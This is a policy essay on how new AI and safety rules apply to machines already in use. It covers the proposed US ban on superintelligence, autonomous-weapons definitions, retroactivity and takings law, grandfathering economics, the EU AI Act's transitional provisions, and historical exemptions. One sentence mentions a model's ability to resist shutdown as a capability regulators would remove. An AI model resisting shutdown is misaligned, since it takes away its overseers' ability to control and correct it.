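Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much more drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They probably introduced it on Wednesday, 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story, reports that the bill was unveiled that Wednesday. MeriTalk (2026) gives the date as 3 September, but the sponsors' announcement from that day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the bill "forthcoming". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also reported that the full text wasn't out yet.

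The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had safety rules and a review process in place. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

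The definition seems to have narrowed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' later release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity. The first wording would have come much closer to covering the general-purpose models that companies already sell, so the later one leaves more room to argue that those models remain legal.

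That difference could affect what happens to machines in use. If a robot depended on a model that the department classed as superintelligent, deploying the model would be illegal and the department would supervise the model's destruction. The robot's owner would need a permanent replacement for the model rather than a backup for a week. An earlier version might work, unless someone could easily modify it to become superintelligent.

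A machine that used a less powerful model would probably keep working during the pause. But its owner might have to wait for updates, including ones that made the machine safer, if the law counted them as development. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown. Removing a capability could change how a model handled ordinary tasks, and the owner would have to test the machine again.

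Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill includes no exemption for existing models, and the plan to monitor AI "at all stages of the lifecycle" suggests that they intend to cover those models. The Los Angeles Times considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a convention that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group has a mandate to finish its proposals before the convention's review conference in November 2026. There is still no treaty, and agreement will be difficult because the group works by consensus, so a single government can block the result. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a nonbinding resolution, by 166 votes to 3, calling for further talks in New York.

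Much of the disagreement is about the definition. The expert group's draft text describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The Phalanx ship defence gun does this in automatic mode, so a treaty banning every weapon that fits the description would ban a system that crews have relied on for decades.

The International Committee of the Red Cross uses a similarly broad definition of autonomous weapons but doesn't want to ban them all. In its 2021 position, it recommended prohibiting those that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. The rest would need human supervision and limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles, with a crew ready to stop it, could remain legal under those rules. A radar-seeking weapon such as the Harpy would be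 harder to justify if it searched a wide area for hours.

China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. It would cover only weapons that meet several conditions, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. The Phalanx meets neither condition. Few weapons in service would meet both, so a ban using this definition would exempt nearly all existing weapons. It would also permit many new ones, since a manufacturer could avoid the ban by including a way to stop the weapon.

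The US Defense Department requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden attacks, as long as they aim at objects such as missiles rather than at people. Because the exemption depends on what the weapon does, a new defensive gun that uses a neural network could qualify as easily as a gun from 1980.

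## When a new rule is retroactive, and whether existing systems should be spared

Most laws and proposals on AI-controlled machines have no clause on existing systems, so judges would often have to decide how a new rule applies to a machine bought years earlier. The owner will probably call the rule retroactive, a word people use for three things: punishing past use, cancelling an approval already given, and regulating the future use of a machine bought before the rule.

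### Three laws for one driverless car

Suppose a taxi company bought a driverless car in 2025. An authority had approved the car's design, the company held an operating permit, and the car carried passengers legally throughout 2026. In 2027 lawmakers conclude that such cars need a second, independent braking system. They could write any of these laws:

1. The company must pay a fine for every trip the car made in 2026 without the second system.
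2. The approval ends as soon as the law takes effect, and the car needs a new one.
3. The approval stands, but from 2028 the car may not carry passengers without the second system.

The fine is the hardest to defend, because the company can't go back and fit the brakes. Under the 2028 rule, it can still fit them, sell the car or park it. Cancelling the approval also affects only future trips, but it withdraws an authority's decision that the company had already spent money relying on. If lawmakers instead declared the approval void from the start, the 2026 trips would become unapproved, and the company might have to pay for them.

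An investor might not see much difference between a retroactive rule and one that applies only from now on. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, gives the example of an investment that pays out evenly over thirty years. If a tax rule changes after the first year and applies only from then on, it still affects 29 of the 30 years' income. Similarly, a taxi that should work for five years but must stop after two loses 60% of its working life, even though its past trips are not penalised.

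### The American and European tests

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf had sued her former employer over sexual harassment by a colleague. While her appeal was pending, Congress passed a law that let victims claim damages, and the Court refused to apply the law to harassment that had happened before it passed.

The Court asks whether a law "attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment". A law does this if it takes away rights people had when they acted, increases their liability for past conduct, or adds duties to finished transactions. Congress can still pass such a law, but it has to state clearly that the law applies to past events, because judges otherwise presume that it doesn't. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment. Congress therefore couldn't make the 2026 trips a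 crime, and it would need explicit wording to impose a civil payment for them.

A law isn't retroactive just because it upsets someone's plans. The Court's example is a ban on gambling, which harms a person who has started building a casino but applies only to future gambling. The 2028 braking rule works the same way. In a separate opinion, Justice Scalia proposed looking at the activity a rule regulates. A rule on carrying passengers regulates trips, so it applies to trips taken after it takes effect, no matter when the car was bought. A rule on selling cars wouldn't cover this car, because it was sold in 2025. Under either approach, a law that regulates use will usually cover existing machines even if it has no clause about them.

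Cancelling the approval is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether the approval gave the company a lasting right. The Court accepts that any test will "leave room for disagreement in hard cases".

The EU's Court of Justice and Germany's Constitutional Court make a similar distinction. True retroactivity changes the legal consequences of something that ended before the law existed, as the fine does. Apparent retroactivity applies a new law to the future of a situation that began earlier and continues, as the braking rule does. European judges allow true retroactivity only in exceptional cases. They usually allow apparent retroactivity, but may still weigh the owner's legitimate expectations against the public interest, which can push lawmakers to include a transition period. Under *Landgraf*, an American court that finds a rule isn't retroactive doesn't weigh these interests,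 though the owner can still claim compensation separately.

### Permits and product approvals

In many places a driverless taxi needs two kinds of permission. One is a product approval for the design, which an authority normally gives once, before the car goes on sale. The other is an operating permit for the service, which comes with conditions and which the authority can suspend or revoke, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles has done.

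A company with a revocable permit has the weaker claim when the law changes. It only had a right to operate until the state revoked the permit, and it could account for that risk before buying any cars. It can usually demand notice and a hearing, but neither guarantees that it will get the permit back.

A product approval is more like a finished decision. The authority examined the design and found that it met the standards at the time. The buyer may be a family or a hospital that never dealt with the authority and had no reason to think the decision was provisional. But an approval does not guarantee that standards will stay the same, and authorities can generally order a recall if a product turns out to be dangerous.

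A regulator who is unsure about a new kind of machine has a reason to issue permits that expire, because refusing to renew a two-year permit upsets fewer expectations than cancelling an approval with no end date.

### When loss of use requires compensation

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. If a state seized the taxi, it would owe the company the taxi's value. If the state only stopped the taxi from driving itself, the company would still own it. To decide whether the state owed compensation, a court would usually weigh the size of the loss, the company's reasonable expectations and the nature of the state's action.

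Owners who claim that a new rule has taken their property seldom win when the rule's purpose is safety. After Kansas banned alcohol production in the 1880s, a brewer whose building had lost most of its value made this argument, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1887. The Court is more sympathetic when a rule destroys all the value of a piece of land. But it said in 1992 that owners of movable goods, at least those meant for sale, should know that new regulation might make the goods worthless.

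The outcome could depend on what a machine can still do without its AI. A driverless taxi with a steering wheel would keep some value as an ordinary car, but without a steering wheel it might be worth little more than its parts. A refinery that had to remove a learned controller would lose some efficiency but could probably keep refining oil, so its owner would have a weak claim.

Germany paid for some losses when it closed its nuclear power stations. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, it ordered them to shut years earlier than the previous law allowed. The Constitutional Court held in 2016 that the closures were lawful, but the owners deserved compensation for some of the electricity they could no longer produce. The Court also protected money they had invested in the few months after parliament extended the plants' lives in 2010. The government later agreed to pay four companies about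 €2.4 billion. An owner who invests because of a specific official decision has a much stronger claim to compensation than one who assumes the law won't change.

### Whether owners could rely on the old law

Lawmakers can choose to spare existing machines even where the law doesn't require it. People who favour this usually argue that owners reasonably relied on the old law, that changing a finished machine costs more than changing a design, and that unexpected changes in the law make people less willing to invest.

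Owners rely on the law, since no company would buy a taxi it expected to be illegal. Frisch (2007) sets out the traditional objection to retroactive laws, which is that people act to gain some advantage and a retroactive law changes the result after they have acted. The objection is strongest against the fine, because the company can't undo the trips. It is weaker against the braking rule, although the company can't undo the purchase either.

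It is more doubtful whether the reliance was reasonable. Kaplow calls the argument circular. Laws change often, and everyone knows that legislatures exist to change them, so owners are entitled to expect protection only if the law already promises it. In *Landgraf*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who wrote that if the law protected everyone who had relied on it, "the whole body of our law would be ossified forever".

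This reply seems right about the law in general, but some owners have had much more warning than others. A person who bought an insulin pump on a doctor's advice had little reason to follow debates about AI policy, while a company that orders a thousand robots when Congress is considering AI bills can't claim to be as surprised by a new rule.

Kaplow also objects that people who want relief for losses rarely discuss gains. A ban on driverless taxis would hurt their owners and help taxi firms with human drivers. If the owners deserve compensation, consistency might require a tax on the other firms' extra profits, which few supporters of compensation would propose.

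### How protection affects what people buy

Owners who expect protection from new rules may buy machines they would otherwise have avoided. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that legal uncertainty is in many respects like any other business uncertainty. A company that expects the government to cover its legal risk will invest too much in things that may turn out to deserve a ban.

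Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and would earn $130,000 over its life (the figures are invented). There is a 40% chance that evidence will show it to be dangerous and that lawmakers will ban it before it earns anything. The choice then depends on how the buyer expects lawmakers to treat existing robots:

| Expected treatment | Buyer's expected income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $78,000 | Doesn't buy |
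| Refund of the purchase price after a ban | $118,000 | Buys |
| Full exemption from the ban | $130,000 | Buys |

An exemption leaves a robot that lawmakers consider dangerous in use, so the people near it bear the risk, whereas taxpayers would bear it under a refund.

The argument assumes that lawmakers ban things for good reasons. If they might ban the robot because it is unpopular or because a competitor lobbied them, the buyer's caution could deprive society of a useful machine. The Supreme Court similarly warned in *Landgraf* that legislatures under political pressure might use retroactive laws against unpopular groups. Kaplow wrote in 2003 that he had meant to offer a way of analysing the problem rather than a general rule. He blamed some misreadings of the 1986 article on his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

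### The cost of changing what already exists

The strongest reason to spare existing machines is economic and has little to do with fairness. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, Shavell (2008) notes that an existing machine often has some protection already, so a better device adds only the difference in safety, but the owner has to pay its full price.

In Shavell's main example, an owner's existing device leaves a 7% risk of a $700,000 accident, an expected loss of $49,000. A better device costs $20,000 and cuts the risk to 5%, an expected loss of $35,000. The owner should keep the old device, because replacing it would cost $20,000 and prevent only $14,000 of expected harm. Someone building a new machine has no existing device and should install the better one.

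The result is sensitive to the details, as Shavell's variations on the example show:

| Situation | Net cost of changing | Expected harm prevented | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | $20,000 | $14,000 | Exempt |
| Old device needs $9,000 of upkeep | $11,000 | $14,000 | Change |
| Owner can resell the old device for $10,000 | $10,000 | $14,000 | Change |
| Accident would cost $900,000; a $22,000 device cuts the risk to 4% | $22,000 | $27,000 | Change |
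| Same, plus $8,000 to refit the site | $30,000 | $27,000 | Exempt |
| Same, but refitting costs $1,000 during a planned renovation | $23,000 | $27,000 | Change |

This reasoning applies only to precautions that last. Regular inspections cost the same each year whether the machine is old or new, so every owner should follow a new rule about them. If a taxi company can lower its cars' top speed overnight with a software update, it has no good claim to an exemption for its old cars. It might have one if the rule requires a second braking system.

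Many learned controllers were in use before any AI-specific safety rule applied to them. According to Shavell, an owner who took no earlier precaution gets the full benefit of a new one, so only the extra cost of adding it to a finished machine can justify an exemption. The case for exempting a robot is therefore stronger if it has an outdated emergency stop than if it has none.

Property law often follows this pattern. A house 30 feet from the road can usually stay there after a new rule requires 50 feet, because moving it would be very expensive and the benefit is mostly a better view. But owners of existing property may have to put up safety fences, which cost little and can prevent serious injuries.

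Shavell thinks critics of exemptions have overlooked the difference between strict liability and safety standards. Under strict liability, owners pay for all the harm they cause, so they already have an incentive to replace a device when that is worthwhile, and an exemption would only weaken that incentive. Under a safety standard, the regulator decides whether a device must be replaced and can exempt owners for whom the change would be wasteful. Firms also can't install something worse in the hope of a later exemption, because the existing standard determines what they install.

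That last point is less convincing for AI, because companies often choose for themselves whether to let a learned model control a process and whether to keep staff who can run it by hand. If they expect an exemption, they have less reason to pay for those staff. Shavell acknowledges that regulation doesn't control every choice that affects risk.

Regulators would also need to know what each change costs, and they would often have to rely on averages. For learned controllers in factories, they may not even know which owners to ask. Where it is impractical to treat existing and new systems separately, Shavell recommends keeping the old rule for everyone until the benefits of changing it outweigh the waste.

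### Whether surprise deters investment

A sudden rule probably discourages investment, but Shavell doubts that this is always bad. A company that meets a safety standard usually doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has an incentive to do more of a risky activity than is good for society. Fear of stricter standards offsets some of that incentive. He makes an exception for standards that lawmakers change without a proper reason.

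Insurance could reduce operators' losses from a new rule, but Shavell argues in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014) that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, mainly because the losses tend to occur together. A ban on driverless taxis, for example, would hit every operator on the same day, leaving an insurer with few unaffected customers whose premiums could cover the claims. In 2008 Shavell had agreed with Kaplow that governments shouldn't use exemptions as a form of insurance, because people could buy insurance privately.

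Shavell concludes that a new standard should generally be less strict than it would be if people could insure against it. That supports milder rules but doesn't show that old machines should be fully exempt. Masur and Nash (2010), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief*, observe that scholars now accept that some relief may be appropriate, and ask which institution should decide when to give it.

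### Acting before robots spread

Each year that a rule is delayed, more machines are already in use when it takes effect. If the second braking system cost $10,000 per car (an invented figure), fitting it to Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars would cost $40 million. If Waymo reaches its target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, the same rule would cost $200 million, and more people would have a reason to oppose it.

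Vermeer and colleagues make a similar argument about robots. Engineers added network connections to many older machines whose control systems were never meant to have them. Robotics is young enough to avoid repeating this, but users' habits will become harder to change as robots spread. The researchers don't want governments to wait for a catastrophe or a near miss before acting.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone fully understands its effects, and that people depend on it by the time the effects are clear. Liu divides the lag into the time it takes to notice what machines are doing, the time institutions take to respond (not counting public statements), and the time before help reaches the people affected. The paper is mainly about jobs, and Liu concedes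 that data on robots with general AI models are thin. Installation costs and safety certification could also slow the spread of these robots, which would give governments more time.

Shavell's model gives another reason to be strict early. Suppose an accident is equally likely to cost any amount from $100,000 to $1 million, for an average of $550,000. A precaution that owners can change each year should be set for that average. A precaution built into the machine should be somewhat stronger, because it will keep reducing risk in later years, when replacing it may no longer be worthwhile.

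The opposing view is that early rules preserve early mistakes. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that regulators have to guess how a technology will develop and that agencies find their rules slow and difficult to update. Large companies can also influence the rules in ways that keep out competitors. For example, a rule written in 2026 might require lidar on every driverless car. That would suit Waymo, which already uses lidar, and shut out Tesla. If cameras later proved just as safe, new cars would still have to carry lidar until someone changed the rule.

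Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as the right to sue for injuries. That avoids setting a standard too early, and if liability is strict, it also avoids the question of exemptions. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and a company may not be able to pay for the worst accidents.

The case for acting early is strongest for parts that are cheap to design in and expensive to add later, such as a manual valve or a physical emergency stop. It is weaker for software limits that a developer can apply to thousands of machines at once. A rule that requires a working fallback is less likely to lock in a poor design than one that names a particular sensor or type of model, because it leaves engineers free to improve the controller.

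## How exemptions for existing systems work, and what they cause

Lawmakers who exempt existing machines must decide how long the exemption lasts, which duties it covers and what counts as existing. Such an exemption is usually called grandfathering. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to voting laws of the Jim Crow era. American states put up barriers to voting but waived them for people whose grandparents had been eligible voters, which generally meant white citizens. The word now describes any law that is easier on existing things than on new ones.

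### Four designs

If a law required driverless taxis to have a second braking system, it could treat taxis already in service in any of these ways:

- A permanent exemption lets them run without the second system until they wear out.
- An exemption with a sunset ends on a fixed date, when every taxi needs the system regardless of its age.
- An exemption from some duties waives the braking system but not, for example, crash reports or a lower top speed.
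- A conditional exemption ends if the taxi changes owner, place or use.

Lawmakers can combine these. They might waive the braking system until 2031, or until the owner sells the car if that happens sooner.

A sale is a convenient moment to end an exemption, because the buyer and seller are already negotiating a price and can include the cost of meeting the new rules. Massachusetts, for example, generally requires a septic tank inspection when an owner sells a house, and somebody has to fix a tank that fails. But owners may keep machines they would otherwise have sold. A company could also avoid losing the exemption by selling the subsidiary that owns its robots instead of the robots.

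Where the danger depends on the surroundings, it makes more sense to end the exemption when a machine moves or changes use than when it is sold. A delivery robot that is safe on a quiet campus may not be safe in a city centre. But this rule is harder to enforce, because a sale leaves paperwork and a regulator may never learn that a robot has moved across town.

### What the cut-off date attaches to

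The law must also specify what has to exist before the cut-off date. This can be a product type, a single unit, or a deployment, meaning a particular machine at work in a particular place.

Suppose a manufacturer sold 1,000 robots of one model before the cutoff date. By then, customers had put 800 of them to work and still had 200 in boxes. The manufacturer then sells another 5,000 without changing the design, and owners move 100 of the working robots to new sites.

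| Cut-off attaches to | Robots spared | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product type | 6,000 | Later robots of the same model are exempt too |
| Single unit | 1,000 | Every robot sold before the date is exempt, even in its box |
| Deployment | 700 | Only robots already at work are exempt, and only where they were |

Software makes it harder to choose whether an exemption should apply to a product type, a deployment or a unit. A developer that has sold the same learned controller to ten refineries has one product type and ten deployments, but "unit" means little when a copy costs nothing to make. A language model that operates a million door locks from a data centre could count as one deployment or a million.

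### Article 111 of the EU's AI Act

Article 111 of the EU's AI Act uses several of these designs. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the current wording, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Paragraph | Systems | On the market or in use before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI in the EU's own large IT systems, such as its border and visa databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
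| 2 | Other high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| 2 | High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| 3 | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| 4 | Systems that generate images, audio, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

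Paragraph 1 concerns databases and has little to do with machines. Paragraph 2 matters most for physical control, because it covers AI safety components. Its exemption for private owners has no end date. If a gas company installs a learned safety monitor in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly, the monitor can stay exempt for as long as it works.

The 2026 amendment makes this exemption much wider by attaching it to the product type. According to one of its recitals, a company that lawfully sells one unit in the EU before the date can keep selling identical units afterwards, with no new duties or certificates. A company that sold its first pressure monitor on 1 December 2027 could sell a thousand identical ones in 2035, all exempt, while a competitor whose first sale came two days later would have to comply in full. But the article containing the exemption doesn't mention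 types or models. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but can't let them override its text, so a court might read the exemption more narrowly.

Delaying the high-risk rules also enlarged the exemption. Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* points out that the original cut-off was 2 August 2026. The final dates give companies 16 more months to sell exempt systems for critical infrastructure and two more years for regulated products. The EU says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The EU's two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), had expressed concern about the delay because AI was changing so quickly.

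Public authorities get a temporary exemption instead of a permanent one. The provider and the authority must both comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed the system. A city waterworks and a private one could therefore run the same unchanged AI system, and only the city would have to bring it up to standard. The Act's recitals justify the difference by citing public accountability. That is a reasonable ground for being strict with the city, but the private waterworks' customers usually can't switch suppliers either.

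Driverless cars and factory machinery don't need the exemption because they come under their own product laws. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, and the treatment of factory machines already sold will depend on those requirements. Under the amendment, AI intended only to optimise performance or automate a task has no "safety function". A controller that saves steam might therefore not be high-risk, although the definition still covers a component whose failure would endanger people.

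Under paragraph 3, developers of older general-purpose models get two years to comply. This probably affects few machines, since developers will have replaced most of those models by August 2027. Paragraph 4 gives companies only four months to bring their systems into compliance. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they don't have to mark content already in circulation, though the Commission recommends it where technically feasible.

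None of these exemptions protects a banned practice. Paragraphs 1 and 2 leave the bans in Article 5 in force, and the amendment describes the banned practices as "particularly harmful and abusive" and contrary to fundamental rights. Article 5 forbids using AI systems for these practices, as well as selling them for that purpose, so an exemption for existing systems would allow what the law is meant to stop. For instance, a warehouse robot that used its camera to judge workers' emotions would generally be illegal, no matter when the warehouse bought it.

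Companies get some notice before a ban takes effect. The first bans took effect six months after the Act entered into force. Two new ones, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, start on 2 December 2026. No ban in Article 5 targets physical control, so a valve controller is unlikely to lose its exemption because of a ban.

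### Coal boilers under the Clean Air Act

Some of the best evidence on the effects of exemptions comes from American coal power. In 1977 Congress set strict sulphur dioxide limits for new boilers and for old ones that had been substantially modified. Large power-station boilers had to remove up to 90% of the gas, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to clean the exhaust. Bialek and colleagues cite official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average between 2002 and 2014.

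Boilers already in use were exempt. Lawmakers thought a boiler lasted about thirty years, so they expected the exempt ones to be gradually retired. But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018.

Some boilers might have lasted that long without the exemption. To isolate its effect, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same study, compared exempt boilers with boilers subject to the rules. It accounted for differences between the boilers and for each state's own sulphur limits. This comparison was possible partly because the federal rules varied with a boiler's size and use, so boilers of a similar age could face different requirements.

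The exemption cut a boiler's annual chance of retiring by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and added about 1,150 operating hours a year. Those figures imply annual retirement rates of 1.6% with the exemption and 4% without it. If both rates held for twenty years, 72 of every 100 boilers would still be running with the exemption, compared with 44 without it.

The exemption therefore made new boilers relatively expensive, so owners kept the old ones longer and ran them harder. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide did up to $2.5 billion of damage a year. The 2022 draft found smaller effects on retirement and operating hours but put the damage in 1998 alone at $65 billion, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its cost. The draft also found a weaker effect in states with their own strict sulphur rules, which suggests that other laws can limit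 the damage from a generous exemption.

### Medical devices sold before 1976

When the United States began requiring general safety reviews of medical devices in 1976, Congress let devices already on sale stay on the market. It also created a shortcut for new devices, which lets a manufacturer get clearance by showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. That older device may have been cleared the same way, and the chain can go back to a product from before 1976.

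Each comparison in the chain may be reasonable even if the last device has little in common with the first. In 2005 the FDA cleared the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant, through such a chain, without requiring a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. Surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips worldwide. Congress had intended the FDA to eventually require full reviews of the riskiest old device types, but the FDA didn't require them for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

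The FDA clears thousands of devices a year through the shortcut, most of them without serious trouble, and a full review of each would delay useful improvements, so one bad implant doesn't show that the shortcut does more harm than good. However, comparing new systems with existing ones would be less reliable for learned controllers. Two neural networks can have the same purpose and layout but behave differently because they learned from different data. If a law exempted robots "equivalent" to existing ones, a new robot might formally qualify even though it moved in ways the old one never did.

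### Foreign-made drones and robots

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has applied a type exemption to drones. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. In December 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that poses a security risk, which prevents new models from getting authorisation. The FCC (2025) presented this as a way to act without disrupting the use of drones it had already authorised.

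Guidance that the FCC (2026) published in January lets importers and shops keep selling previously authorised models and lets owners keep flying them, so the number of exempt drones can keep growing. Part of the reason for the rule was security agencies' warning that foreign drones could be used for surveillance and data theft, and a drone built next year to an old design could still be used for both. The agencies were also worried about dependence on foreign suppliers, which a ban on new models may slowly reduce.

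The exemption isn't guaranteed to last. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that an October 2025 FCC order created a process for stopping further imports and sales of equipment the agency had already authorised. If the FCC used this process against drones, dealers could be left with stock they couldn't sell. A separate exemption, for drones and components that the Department of War has cleared or that meet a domestic-content standard, expires on 1 January 2027.

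In July 2026 the FCC extended the approach to foreign-made power inverters and "advanced robotic devices". Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* describes the robotic devices as mobile, networked robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), have sensors and use software, including AI, to navigate at least partly by themselves. That seems to cover many warehouse robots and humanoids, but not a welding arm bolted to the floor. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that the rule depends on where a robot was produced, so an American-made robot with the same software can still get authorisation.

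This exemption often doesn't cover updates. Even minor changes to authorised equipment often need a new authorisation, which a robot on the list generally can't get. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, the FCC has waived some of these restrictions until 1 January 2029 so that existing robots can receive software updates that protect consumers. Unless the FCC extends the waiver, owners may still be able to use their robots legally after that date, but the makers may not be allowed to fix newly discovered security flaws. A networked machine with a permanent exemption becomes more dangerous over time if the exemption doesn't also allow repairs.

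### Refrigerants and leaded petrol

Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by restricting new production first and letting old equipment wear out. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, developed countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996. People could keep their old fridges and car air conditioners and refill them with recycled or stockpiled gas. As CFCs became scarce and expensive, more owners converted or replaced the equipment. Higher prices also attracted smugglers, who brought in CFCs from countries with later deadlines.

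The United States took a similar approach to leaded petrol. From 1975 most new cars needed unleaded fuel because they had catalytic converters, which are ruined by lead. Filling stations kept selling leaded petrol for older cars while regulators reduced its lead content, and selling it for road vehicles became illegal only in 1996. Some drivers put leaded petrol in newer cars because it was cheaper.

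In both cases the old machines kept needing something that governments could restrict. So does a robot that depends on a language model in a data centre. A law could stop the model's developer from taking on new robot customers, then reduce its service to existing ones over several years. But a learned controller that runs on a refinery's own computers may need nothing from its supplier after installation except updates. Restricting updates could push the refinery to replace the controller, but it would also block safety fixes.

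### How many machines an exemption leaves running

A long gap between a rule's announcement and its cut-off date can multiply the number of exempt machines. If lawmakers announce a rule when a taxi fleet has 4,000 cars and it takes effect when the fleet has 20,000, the number of exempt cars grows fivefold. Those fleet sizes come from Waymo's reported plan, which Stumpf describes as 14 months of growth. The example assumes that every car lasts exactly five years and that the exemption applies to individual cars.

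On the cut-off date, the oldest of the 16,000 added cars is 14 months old. Three years later it is four years and two months old, so all 16,000 are still running. Some of the original 4,000 may also still be running then, depending on how old they were at the announcement. The first of the added cars retires ten months later, and the last retires five years after the cut-off.

The five-year life is a guess. If the cars lasted only four years, the oldest of the 16,000 would start leaving service just before the three-year point.

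A cut-off on the day of the announcement would exempt 4,000 cars instead of 20,000. If the exemption covered the product type instead, and the company kept adding 1,000 cars a month of the same design, another 36,000 cars would be exempt after three years.

Factory robots would take even longer to replace. The International Federation of Robotics reports 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed in a year. At that rate, it would take 8.4 years to install as many new robots as are in use today. If installations grew by 10% a year, they would reach that number during the seventh year.

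Assuming that robots last twelve years and that the ages of today's robots are evenly spread, about 30% of them, or 1.5 million, would still be working after 8.4 years. The real number could be higher because factories have bought more robots in recent years, so today's robots are younger than an even spread implies. Only some of these robots use AI, so most would not need an exemption from an AI rule.

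### Rushing to beat the cut-off

An exemption gives companies a reason to deploy machines earlier than planned. The 16,000 taxis in the example don't include any deployed early for this reason, since they come from a growth plan that didn't depend on any new rule. If each exempt car saved its operator $10,000 (an invented figure), the operator would gain by ordering next year's cars early, as long as storage and financing cost less than $10,000 per car.

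Under the EU's type exemption, a manufacturer needs to sell only one unit of each design before the date. It therefore has a strong reason to finish designs quickly, but little reason to sell customers extra units to stockpile. A hurried design could then stay on sale for years, and the manufacturer might hesitate to improve it because a significant change would end the exemption.

Lawmakers can reduce the rush by setting the cut-off on the day they announce the rule, but companies then have to plan around a proposal that may change or never become law. A California agency that put off buying AI in 2025 because of SB 833, the state's bill on human oversight of infrastructure, would have waited for a bill that never became law. A politician could also unfairly halt a company's sales just by introducing a bill. A compromise is to exempt machines that customers had already ordered under a binding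 contract, but officials would then have to check the contracts for false dates.

### Keeping old equipment longer

An exemption can lengthen a machine's life, as it did with the coal boilers, and the same could happen with AI. Software usually ages faster than a boiler, and competition may push a taxi company to replace its cars regardless of the law. A refinery has less reason to replace a controller that works. If new controllers need an expensive safety assessment and the old one doesn't, the refinery may keep the old one for decades, while fewer and fewer of its staff remember how to run the unit by hand.

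Setting an end date for the exemption limits this effect. If Congress had ended the boilers' exemption after thirty years, in 2007, the remaining owners would have had to fit scrubbers or close. Had boilers worn out as soon as lawmakers expected, the deadline would have cost almost nothing.

The cost of a sunset date falls on owners whose machines are still useful when it arrives. They may also neglect maintenance in the last few years because they will soon have to scrap the machines. A sunset works only if owners expect the deadline to hold. The EU has already postponed its high-risk rules once, so a company might reasonably wait to see whether the 2030 deadline moves too. Staggering the deadlines by the machines' age would avoid a last-minute rush for parts and engineers, but would leave some unsafe machines running longer.

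### Protecting incumbents

An exemption favours companies that already have machines over new entrants, and the size of the advantage depends on what the rule costs. If a second braking system adds $10,000 to a taxi that gives 20 rides a day for five years (invented figures), a new competitor pays about 27 cents more per ride, which is a nuisance but probably won't keep it out of the market. But a scrubber costing tens of millions of dollars could decide whether anyone built a new boiler.

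The advantage is greater under a type exemption, because the established company can expand with exempt machines while its competitor pays for compliance on every machine. The established company therefore also has a reason to support strict rules for new designs.

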